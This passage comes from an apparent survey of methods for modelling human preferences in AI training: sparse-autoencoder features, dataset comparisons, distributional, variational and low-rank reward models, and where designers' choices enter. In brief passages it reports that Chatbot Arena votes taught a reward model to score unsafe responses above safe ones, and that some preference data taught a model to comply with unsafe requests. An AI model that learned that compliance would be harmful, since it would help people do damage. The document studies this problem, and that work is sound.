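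In the Community Alignment data, writing in prose instead of a list has an average β of −0.37. Suppose two equally long replies would otherwise each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If reply A is one standard deviation further towards prose, its chance falls to 1 / (1 + exp(0.37)), or about 41%.

This dislike, the strongest in the dataset, has a larger effect than that suggests when the feature is active, which is in only 16% of pairs. If its active values were all the same size, they would be 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A prose reply would then win about 28% of the time against a list, and the list 72%, a gap of 43 points. Movva and colleagues call this gap the change in win rate and estimate it at −48 points for prose.

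Since each feature has its own regression, overlapping features can each capture the effect of the same preference. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, three of the features that count against a response describe helping with harmful or illegal acts, and all three may reflect a single preference.

### What a dataset can measure

The study's most useful idea is the distinction between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a way the paired responses differ, and an expressed preference is a measurable one that also predicts which response people chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a researcher can check them before paying any annotators.

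If the paired responses never differ on some value, no choice between them can reveal it, however strongly people hold it.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, tested how this affects training. An annotator model chose between responses to PRISM's prompts, always favouring one value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained other models on those choices. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value barely more than before. When one model wrote the candidate responses together, following instructions to represent diverse values, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The annotator model favoured the same value in both cases, so the difference came from the candidate responses.

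Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment around this result. For each opening prompt, a model wrote three responses with diverse values, and the team added one ordinary response. The 3,603 annotators completed a median of 26 conversations each, compared with 6 in PRISM, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt.

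This design changed which features predict annotators' choices. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. In PRISM, many of the features concern whether the model engages with the topic, for example whether it gives substantive information about abortion or declines to express an opinion. In Community Alignment, they more often concern the content of the advice, such as luxury, tradition or spirituality. One feature, "promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority", is active in 20% of pairs and raises the win rate by 17 points. Ordinary sampling would have given annotators few chances to express that preference.

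Asking for responses with diverse values can produce some that stray from the user's request. Responses that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one pair, the user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and one response recommends renting or thrift shopping because "sustainability should be at the forefront". Annotators may simply have disliked the change of subject, so the feature probably measures relevance rather than attitudes to the environment.

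### Seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to the datasets in the table below. The Reddit data uses upvotes on people's comments in place of annotators' choices. Like Huang and colleagues, they removed questions with objectively correct answers. They also removed text that wasn't in English, including 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment.

The table lists some of the most informative features, with the change in win rate for each in percentage points. The division into two columns is approximate.

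| Dataset | Closer to values | Style, format or basic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request: −31 | headings, lists and bold: +19 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability: −34; traditional, cautious choices: +17 | prose instead of lists: −48 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | helps with violent or illegal requests: −14 | neutral tone without profanity: +14 |
| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics: −14; asserts definite opinions: −8 | answers only "yes": −32 |
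| Reddit | anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance: +10 | slang or informal language: +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request: −34 | brief reply without explanation: −28 |
| Tulu 3 | fulfils requests that break content rules: +10 | coherent, fluent language: +43 |

Across the datasets, annotators repeatedly preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Neither preference is a value in Schwartz's sense. The results closest to values mostly concern harm and neutrality. For instance, PRISM's annotators disliked both firm opinions and refusals to take any position, which suggests they wanted the model to discuss controversies without picking a side.

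To compare datasets directly, the researchers chose a dozen general features and used an annotator model to check for them in 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in Anthropic's 2022 data. A critical stance that emphasised harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. The sharpest conflict is over safety. Annotators of Anthropic's 2022 data preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while Arena's users voted against refusals.

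Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets, a common practice, may give a model contradictory training. That seems right whatever causes the datasets to conflict. The conflict may not mean that the annotators disagree, though, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Jokes by Reddit users, for example, may be funnier than those by a 2022 chatbot, so annotators with the same taste could favor jokes in one dataset and not the other.

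### How much the features explain

The features predict annotators' choices less well than a reward model does, but the gap varies widely between datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
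| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four active features per pair. The features retain 84% of what the full embeddings can predict, so a good part of the gap arises before the autoencoder is applied.

The low figure for Anthropic's 2022 data is a weakness, since that dataset is about being helpful and harmless. One likely reason is that the features describe the response but not the request. Refusing is good if someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and bad if they ask how to bake bread, but a single weight for "refuses" has to cover both. When the researchers let the embeddings of prompts and responses interact, the score on this dataset rose from 0.647 to 0.674, compared with an average gain of under 0.01 across the datasets.

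Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it. They therefore compared the features with explanations that Community Alignment's annotators had written. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, an annotator model found that at least one active feature matched the explanation, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The result shows that the features often concern things people noticed, but the model was instructed to ignore direction, so "I liked the list" could match a feature for prose.

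### Reversing a thousand choices on Arena

Three of the five strongest features on Arena show users preferring potentially unsafe responses. Users also disliked responses that avoided sexual content, and this held after the researchers removed every pair in which either response openly refused. So some users wanted the content itself and weren't only annoyed by refusals.

Movva and colleagues then took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed up to 1,000 of the choices so that the refusal won, and trained a small reward model on the changed data. They tested it on *RewardBench 2* (2025), where a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The 8.9% is so far below chance that the reward model must have learned to score unsafe responses higher than safe ones. Accuracy in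 other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The same correction changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A lead of 112 points corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons.

This is the study's best evidence that its features are useful, because reversing relatively few choices had a large effect. The researchers also overruled the annotators here, because they decided that a preference of Arena's users was wrong. Few people would object in this case, but the same procedure could just as easily reverse the preference for traditional choices in Community Alignment.

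Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested more broadly whether such features predict what a model learns. They used a sparse autoencoder on a model's internal activations to find what distinguished preferred from rejected responses in Dolci, an open dataset. They then trained the model on Dolci and measured how its responses changed. Predictions based on these differences accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes across groups of features, and 58% when they looked at particular kinds of prompt. They also predicted that some of the data would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and its safety score fell after training.

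Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model instead of the dataset. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method for finding formatting features and suppressing them while the reward model scores responses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model with the autoencoder built in. One of its features associated with preferred responses covered privacy, respect and responsible communication. These methods show what a reward model has learned, which may differ from what annotators wanted.

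### A weight for each annotator

A single β for the whole dataset hides disagreement. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each annotator a and feature j:

β_(j,a) ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

The weights follow a bell curve around the average β_j, and τ_j measures their spread. We can use these two numbers to estimate roughly how many annotators have the opposite preference to the average.

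| Feature | Average β | Spread τ | Annotators who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

(Movva and colleagues report 18% for prose.) Annotators disagree most about formatting, and about half as much about the features closest to values. When the researchers split the annotators in half and ranked the features by spread in each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.77, so the pattern is fairly stable.

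The preference for prose or lists also varied with annotators' age, education and gender. Political leaning was linked to the weights for sustainability and spiritual reflections, and country was linked to the weight for traditional choices that respect authority. The researchers list these links with significance levels, which don't give the size or direction of the differences.

They then personalised predictions using only the weight for prose. After 16 conversations with an annotator, the score on that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1%. With few conversations, the score improved faster if they picked ones in which the responses differed strongly in format. They restricted personalisation to formatting because a model that adapts to each user's politics could create an echo chamber. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method could learn one person's values.

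### The remaining choices

| Choice | Setting | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | similar features with ModernBERT on Anthropic's 2022 data |
| Random starting point | one run | similar features in a second run on the same data |
| Number of features | 32, about four active | with 128, three times as many distinct features on Community Alignment |
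| Naming model | GPT-5, checked by GPT-5-mini | no comparison reported |
| Significance threshold | 0.05 divided by the number of tests | no comparison reported |
| Length | held constant | without this, features that resemble length appear |

The chosen number of features has the clearest effect. On the Community Alignment dataset, setting it to 32 produced 24 distinct, well-named features, and setting it to 128 produced 72. Predictions were no more accurate at 128, so accuracy doesn't show how many preferences the data contains. An earlier version of the study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

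The tests of the embedding model and the starting point are less reassuring than they look. The researchers matched each feature to the closest one in the other run and printed five examples from each test. One example matches a feature about withholding instructions for a "harmful or rude action" with one about responding briefly without specific information. The first sounds like a moral preference and the second like a preference about style. If these are the same feature, whether it seems moral depends on which name it is given.

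Larger autoencoders can vary far more between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that runs of a network with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. They also found that TopK autoencoders, the type Movva and colleagues use, depend more on the starting point than an older type does. A network with 32 features should vary less, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that do recur carry most of the predictive signal. So this problem probably doesn't affect the strongest preferences in the tables, but it is more likely to affect the weak ones.

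A different method can still produce a different list. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes another automatic search for features and also applies it to Anthropic's 2022 data. The feature with the largest positive weight there was "includes educational content", which has no close counterpart among the 24 that Movva and colleagues found. In both lists, confused or evasive responses lose. Movva and colleagues also found differences when they compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI. Their method found more specific features, such as the preference for unsafe responses in Arena, while the principles that a language model wrote for Inverse Constitutional AI were broader.

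In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to narrow the possible reasons for a choice in advance. They point out that someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably didn't do so because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model cannot rule that out. They have a language model list reasons for choosing each option, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, and find a direction in the embedding for each dimension. People can then see what the model infers from their choices and correct it. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further.

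Letting people correct the inferences is an advantage over guessing from choices alone. But the dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, and they consist of reasons that are sensible according to a language model. A search for such reasons might have missed that people reject advice for mentioning sustainability. The autoencoder found this pattern because it can find patterns without a sensible reason for them.

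## Latent-dimension models of disagreement between annotators

Movva and colleagues first found and named features, then measured how annotators differ on them. Other researchers start from the disagreement and look for latent dimensions that would explain it. These are unobserved quantities, such as a preference for caution, on which annotators might differ. An ordinary reward model cannot represent them because it gives each response the same score for everyone.

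### What one score does to disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the criterion they were instructed to use, and momentary lapses.

They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average chance that an annotator prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

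Suppose annotators compare three replies to the woman with the start-up offer. Reply A tells her to take the job, reply B suggests asking her employer for six months' leave to try it, and reply C tells her to stay. Fifty-five percent of the annotators rank them A > B > C, and the other 45% rank them B > C > A.

| Reply | Chance against A | Chance against B | Chance against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
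| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both other replies. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score, and on a single scale a higher score also raises B's predicted chance of beating A.

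B is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% rank A last. But the result depends on C. Without C, A would have won by 55 to 45. The investigators can therefore change which reply the reward model favours, and with it which values, without any annotator changing their mind. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, and A would win.

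*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. It also notes that voters choose among a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot's possible responses are practically endless and change as the model learns. The Borda result therefore indicates the direction of the distortion more reliably than its size.

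Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ordinary reward model does recover it if hidden context makes people's scores vary in the same way for every response. Random mistakes might meet that condition, but disagreements about values usually won't, because people agree about some responses and disagree about others.

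### Detecting disagreement without explaining it

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, each response x has a mean μ(x) and a spread s(x), and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using a bell curve. A wide spread means that the score depends heavily on something the model cannot see. The researchers summarise a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from hidden context.

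A test of this method used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined value showed that the data mixed two criteria, although the method had no labels for which criterion each comparison used.

An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. A second version of the distributional model, which used the spread to score each response by the low end of its range, did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

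A wide spread still shows only that something is missing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that preference pairs cannot determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The r² figures are unaffected, since doubling changes both parts of the ratio equally. To determine the size, the paper proposes also comparing each response with two fixed reference levels. But neither method can predict that a particular annotator will prefer the cautious reply.

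### Inferring a hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make the score depend on the user. Each user has a hidden variable z, which is a short list of numbers, and r(x, z) is the score of response x for a user with that z. The method has three parts:

1. A network called the encoder reads a few of the user's choices and returns a bell curve over possible values of z. It returns a curve and not a single value because a few choices leave a lot of doubt.
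2. The method draws a value of z from that curve.
3. The reward model combines z with the embedding of each response and computes the scores. The gap between two scores becomes a probability through the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

Training the encoder and the reward model together means maximising the following quantity, averaged over users h:

E[ log P(choices of h | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | D_h) ‖ p(z) )

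D_h is the set of choices that the encoder reads, and q(z | D_h) is the curve it returns. E is the average over values of z drawn from that curve. The expression in brackets is higher when the model predicts the user's choices better. If two users always disagree about length, a single score can give each of their choices a probability of only 50% (logarithm −0.69). If z distinguishes the user who likes long replies from the other, the probability might rise to 88% (logarithm −0.13).

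KL measures how far the user's curve is from p(z), a standard bell curve centred on zero that is the same for everyone. Subtracting it keeps the encoder from producing an elaborate profile from only three or four choices. β sets the strength of this penalty.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In one dataset, two users rank four kinds of pet and disagree about the middle two. In the others, each user always picks the response that GPT-4 had scored higher on one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows accuracy with GPT-2, a small language model.

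| Simulated users | One score for all | Distributional model | Variational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two criteria | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four criteria | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The method can recover hidden differences between users. But Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so with two criteria a single score could do little better than chance. They had also created the differences themselves, so when the inferred values of z fall into two clusters, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, the method has recovered differences they had built into the data. They say they had to build their own data because large datasets from diverse real users did not yet exist.

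Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail unnoticed because the model learns to ignore z. The KL term is zero if the encoder returns the standard curve for every user, so when the reward model can predict most choices from the responses alone, ignoring z is an easy way to raise the total. On a version of the four-criteria data, this happened at every setting of β they tried. The variational model scored 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a single reward model.

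With two criteria, most of the numbers in z did vary between users in the main test, but accuracy was still 62.4% against 62.3%. So a hidden variable that varies between people doesn't necessarily help predict what they choose.

Kim and Kim correct the problem by creating an artificial opposite for every user, with all the user's choices reversed. They train the encoder to give the opposite a z of the same size but the reverse sign, which the encoder can do only if z depends on the choices. Accuracy with four criteria rose to 61.6%, again with simulated users.

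### People as weights on shared dimensions

Low-rank models use a simpler formula. Everyone shares a small set of dimensions φ, and person i has a weight for each:

r_i(x) = w_i · φ(x)

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching dimension and adding the results. For example, one dimension might measure how much a reply focuses on security, and another how much it focuses on growth. A reply about the start-up's funds scores 3 on security and 1 on growth, and a reply about what someone would learn in the job scores 1 and 2. Ann's weights are 0.7 for security and 0.3 for growth, so the replies score 2.4 and 1.3 for her, and she has a 75% chance of choosing the one about funds. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the replies score 1.4 and 1.8 for him, and he has a 40% chance of choosing the one about funds.

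In practice, nobody supplies the dimensions. The model learns φ and everyone's weights together from the choices. For a new person, it keeps φ fixed and estimates only a few weights, which takes much less data than a separate reward model would. The main versions make different assumptions:

| Model | What the weights combine | Limits on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | prototype "ideal points" | none below zero; they add up to 1 |
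| LoRe | shared scoring functions | none below zero; they add up to 1 |
| Decomposed Reward Models | perpendicular directions from principal component analysis | set afterwards from a small sample of choices |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | shared directions | any sign; an average plus a personal deviation |

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024; not the Chen who studied Reddit dilemmas) borrows the ideal-point model from psychology. It assumes that each person has an ideal response, somewhere between several prototypes, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. This suits preferences for a moderate amount of something. For example, someone may want a paragraph of detail rather than one line or two pages, but a weight on a "detail" dimension would imply that more is always better or always worse. A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt, and it fits the weighted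 formula above.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted scoring functions directly. Its weights cannot be negative, so people with opposite tastes need two functions, such as one that favours formal replies and one that favours informal ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) allows negative weights, so a single dimension can represent both tastes. A researcher who counted dimensions to learn how many values people disagree about could therefore get two with *LoRe* and one with the other model, from the same annotators.

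Decomposed Reward Models, from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), find their directions without using data on who made each choice. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first direction matches the majority's preference and the others capture different aspects of the responses. Those directions therefore describe how the responses in the pairs differ, and annotators may or may not disagree about them.

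### 643 newcomers with four choices each

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on data from PRISM's real participants. They dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and split the rest at random into two groups of 643. They trained the shared functions on some of the first group's choices. They treated the second group as newcomers and estimated only their weights, from an average of 3.87 choices each. They then predicted both groups' remaining choices, and repeated the whole procedure with 20 random splits. All the methods used the same embeddings, from an existing reward model.

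| Method | People in training | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One score for all, trained on PRISM | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The margins are about one point. PAL learned the preferences of people it had seen, but both PAL and the variational model did worse than a single score on new people. LoRe did ten points better than the single score on new people, a large gain from so few choices.

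LoRe predicts newcomers' choices exactly as well as those of the people whose choices shaped its functions, which is a little surprising. Part of the gain could come from better shared functions rather than from knowing the individual. Accuracy on newcomers rose steadily as Bose and colleagues gave the model more of the newcomers' choices, which is one sign of real personalisation. A stricter test would be to predict each newcomer's choices using another person's weights. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the weights would hold little personal information.

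The individual weights are unreliable in any case. If all 643 newcomers chose at random, and each made four choices between a cautious reply and a bold one, about 40 of them would pick the cautious reply every time and appear to value security strongly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises LoRe and similar methods for estimating one exact set of weights per person without indicating how uncertain it is.

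### Why the dimensions have no unique meaning

LoRe does not name the functions it learns. Annotators' choices do not determine a unique set of functions, so the responses that score highest on each function are not enough to justify calling one "security" and another "growth".

Take any invertible matrix A, which is a way of mixing the dimensions that one can undo. Replace φ by Aφ and every person's weights w by A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse. Then

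(A^(−T)w) · (Aφ) = wᵀA^(−1)Aφ = w · φ

Every score stays the same, and so does every prediction. For Ann and Ben, one could replace security and growth by their sum and their difference:

| | Security and growth | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reply about funds | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Reply about learning | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Ann's weights | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Ben's weights | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, −0.3 |
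| Ann's scores for the two replies | 2.4, 1.3 | 2.4, 1.3 |
| Ben's scores for the two replies | 1.4, 1.8 | 1.4, 1.8 |

In the left column, security and growth are separate values, and Ann and Ben differ in how much weight they give each. In the right column, they care equally about how much a reply covers overall and disagree on one axis that runs from growth to security. A reader would report two values from the left column but one conflict from the right. Both descriptions predict every possible choice equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot settle which is correct. Anthropic's four Claude axes could likewise be replaced with different axes that predict the same choices.

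Constraints reduce this freedom. LoRe does not allow negative weights, so it could not return the right-hand description, in which Ben has a weight of −0.3. But it could use Ann's and Ben's own scoring functions as its two dimensions. Ann's weights would then be 1 and 0, Ben's would be 0 and 1, and anyone whose tastes lie between theirs would have nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Principal component analysis normally gives only one set of directions, apart from their signs, because it requires them to be perpendicular and puts the one with the most variation first. These requirements are conventions, and nothing about people's values makes perpendicular directions the right ones. The standard normal distribution in Variational Preference Learning doesn't determine the directions either, since it has the same shape in every direction.

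A sparsity constraint favours descriptions in which most weights are zero. If each annotator cares about one thing at a time, mixing the dimensions would give everybody several non-zero weights, so the constraint selects the unmixed dimensions. If annotators care about several things at once, the method still produces a set of dimensions, but the constraint shapes them more than the annotators' preferences do.

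Another option is to report only what the mixing cannot change. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports the average preference across all users and each user's complete preference. Ann's scores, for example, are the same in both columns of the table. This is safer than naming dimensions, but it doesn't produce a list of categories.

### Naming the dimensions first

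Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the dimensions before finding a direction in the embedding for each one. A language model condenses possible reasons for a choice into these dimensions, which for moral dilemmas include privacy, social harmony and adherence to tradition. The language model then judges which of two options has more of each quality. A Bradley–Terry model turns those judgements into a score for every option on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction that best predicts the score.

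Participants made 20 choices each. For about a third of the participants, the researchers used only the choices and compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. The named dimensions predicted other choices better than the random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Ten unnamed directions from principal component analysis did about as well for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. So using named dimensions did not reduce accuracy, which is useful for anyone who wants to inspect a model. But the comparison mainly supports the ten-dimensional space as a whole rather than the individual dimensions, because mixing them within that space would give almost the same predictions under different names.

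The other participants provide better evidence about the names. After each choice, they saw three of the model's inferences in words and could correct them. Some could only keep or remove an inference, and others could change its strength.

| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These accuracy changes are relative to using the named dimensions alone. People respond to the dimensions' names, so their corrections would be unlikely to improve predictions if they understood "privacy" very differently from how the model uses it. The improvement in three of the four cases is therefore some evidence that the names fit.

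Film viewers who could keep or remove inferences about their tastes preferred the corrected summary to the uncorrected one, although the corrected summary predicted their choices no better. People's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

People making corrections also couldn't add a reason that the language model had missed. For example, someone who chose an option out of loyalty to a friend couldn't say so if none of the ten dimensions covered loyalty.

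### Training for dimensions that people can read

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, change the training instead. They use a mixture of experts, a reward model with several small scoring functions (the experts) and a router that reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts. The total score is

r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and the router's weights π add up to 1. In ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts gave similar scores. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training objective:

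- sparsity, so that each prompt depends on few experts
- balance, so that all the experts get used across the whole dataset
- diversity, so that different experts' preferences do not correlate

They first trained five experts on Reddit data with four known topics (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), without giving the model the topic labels. They then assigned each expert a topic based on the prompts that relied most on that expert. "Purity" in the table is the share of those prompts that belong to the assigned topic.

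| | Ordinary training | With the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with an expert of their own | 67% | 100% |
| Purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in predicting choices | 72.9% | 70.2% |

A single reward model scored 70.7%, so on this dataset improving readability eliminated the advantage of having several experts. On a larger and more varied dataset, it lowered the score by about one point, and the sparse version still scored slightly higher than a single model.

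The gain came when the researchers adapted the models to unfamiliar criteria, such as humour or scientific rigour. They kept the experts fixed and adjusted only the router, using 50 choices per criterion. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 72.1% with the sparse version and from 43.9% to 53.5% with the ordinary one. The sparse version evidently improved more because its separate experts are easier to recombine than the ordinary version's near-copies.

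The improvement was only 2.5 points for simulated individuals, each a blend of existing reward models, although the ordinary version got slightly worse. The gains are therefore much larger for single criteria defined by the dataset's makers than for people with mixed tastes.

The experts describe values poorly. The router receives only the prompt, so the experts mostly correspond to kinds of request. One description in the larger study was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and another concerned requests for help with illegal or harmful activities. An expert for advice on personal problems could be very accurate without showing whether its annotators favour security or growth.

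The constraints also affect the results. Wang and colleagues set the number of experts at 5 in one study and 20 in the other. The balance term pushes the model to use the experts equally, even if a single concern dominates the data.

### Disagreement or noise?

All these models are fitted to patterns in annotators' choices, and not every pattern concerns values. An annotator may misread a reply, click without reading, or understand the question differently from everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count such errors as hidden context, so a low r² does not distinguish conflicting values from careless work.

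Asking the same person twice would help show whether annotators disagree because their preferences differ or because each person's choices vary. If everyone has a 73% chance of choosing response A each time, a person who sees the pair again will repeat their choice about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, everyone will repeat their choice. Two different people agree about 61% of the time in both cases, so the usual measures of agreement between annotators can't distinguish them.

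Predicting a person's other choices is a weaker test that needs no repeated judgments. Chance in one choice doesn't help predict the next, so if LoRe's gains on PRISM do come from personal weights, they must reflect something stable. But that could be a habit of picking the first response or a preference for longer ones. Showing some pairs in both orders would reveal the habit, and matching responses for length would remove the influence of length.

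Ambiguity in the question is harder to detect because it can produce stable and predictable differences. For the woman with the start-up offer, one annotator may ask which reply she would enjoy reading and another which would serve her best in five years, though both might agree that her long-term interests matter more. Repeating the question doesn't help here, but clearer instructions do. If the disagreement disappears once everyone judges by the same standard, it came from different interpretations of the question. Annotators' written explanations can also help to find such cases.

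Errors from inattention should follow a different pattern from disagreements over values. Careless annotators will sometimes choose a plainly broken response, so their accuracy on pairs where one response is obviously better gives an estimate of how often they aren't reading. Inattention should also get worse late in a long session, while there is no reason to expect a person's values to change over that time.

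Poddar and colleagues tested only random errors, by reversing some of the choices given to the encoder about each simulated user. With a quarter reversed, the variational model still beat the single reward model, and giving the encoder more choices made it more robust. With half reversed, the choices contained no information about the user, and the advantage disappeared. When trained on data with a single shared preference, the model did no better than an ordinary reward model, as expected. These results are encouraging, but real annotators make more errors on long or difficult pairs, and a model could encode that pattern as a preference about difficult subjects.

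Researchers can also lose real disagreement by trying too hard to avoid noise. Chen and colleagues, who built PAL, argue that many preference datasets come from annotators who follow rigid rubrics, which hide their differences. If a rubric says that the more detailed reply is better, Ann and Ben will both choose it, whatever they think about security and growth. A latent-dimension model could not detect how their values differ from these choices, because the rubric produced their agreement.

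## Designers' choices in all the cases and how much they change the result

Investigators make many choices, including the rubric, before anyone compares two replies. The table lists the main choices in seven of the studies, with a heading for each of the six places where designer bias can enter. Most of the choices in the Claude list's row also apply to the experiments that reuse that list.

| Study | Sample | What counts | Labelling | Number | Names | Validation |
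|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | a week of subjective Claude chats | any consideration that appears to guide a reply | Claude | five top categories, set in advance | Claude, then the researchers | people approve finished labels |
| Anthropic (2026) | chats balanced across three models and 20 languages | 339 values on a checklist | Claude | four axes | the researchers | match with the models' reputations; translated chats |
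| Ye and colleagues | text by models; 33 models under 21 instructions | value words behind short statements | an evaluator model | five factors, from a bend in a plot | the researchers | comparison with Schwartz's values |
| Chen and colleagues | four Reddit forums | the main value behind each option | GPT-4o | four top categories | GPT-4o, then the researchers | researchers approve finished labels |
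| Findeis and colleagues | AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, PRISM | a short rule that predicts choices | GPT models | usually five principles | the model that writes the rule | prediction of choices |
| Movva and colleagues | seven preference datasets | a recurring difference between responses | a sparse autoencoder | 32 features | GPT-5 | names applied to new pairs; prediction of choices |
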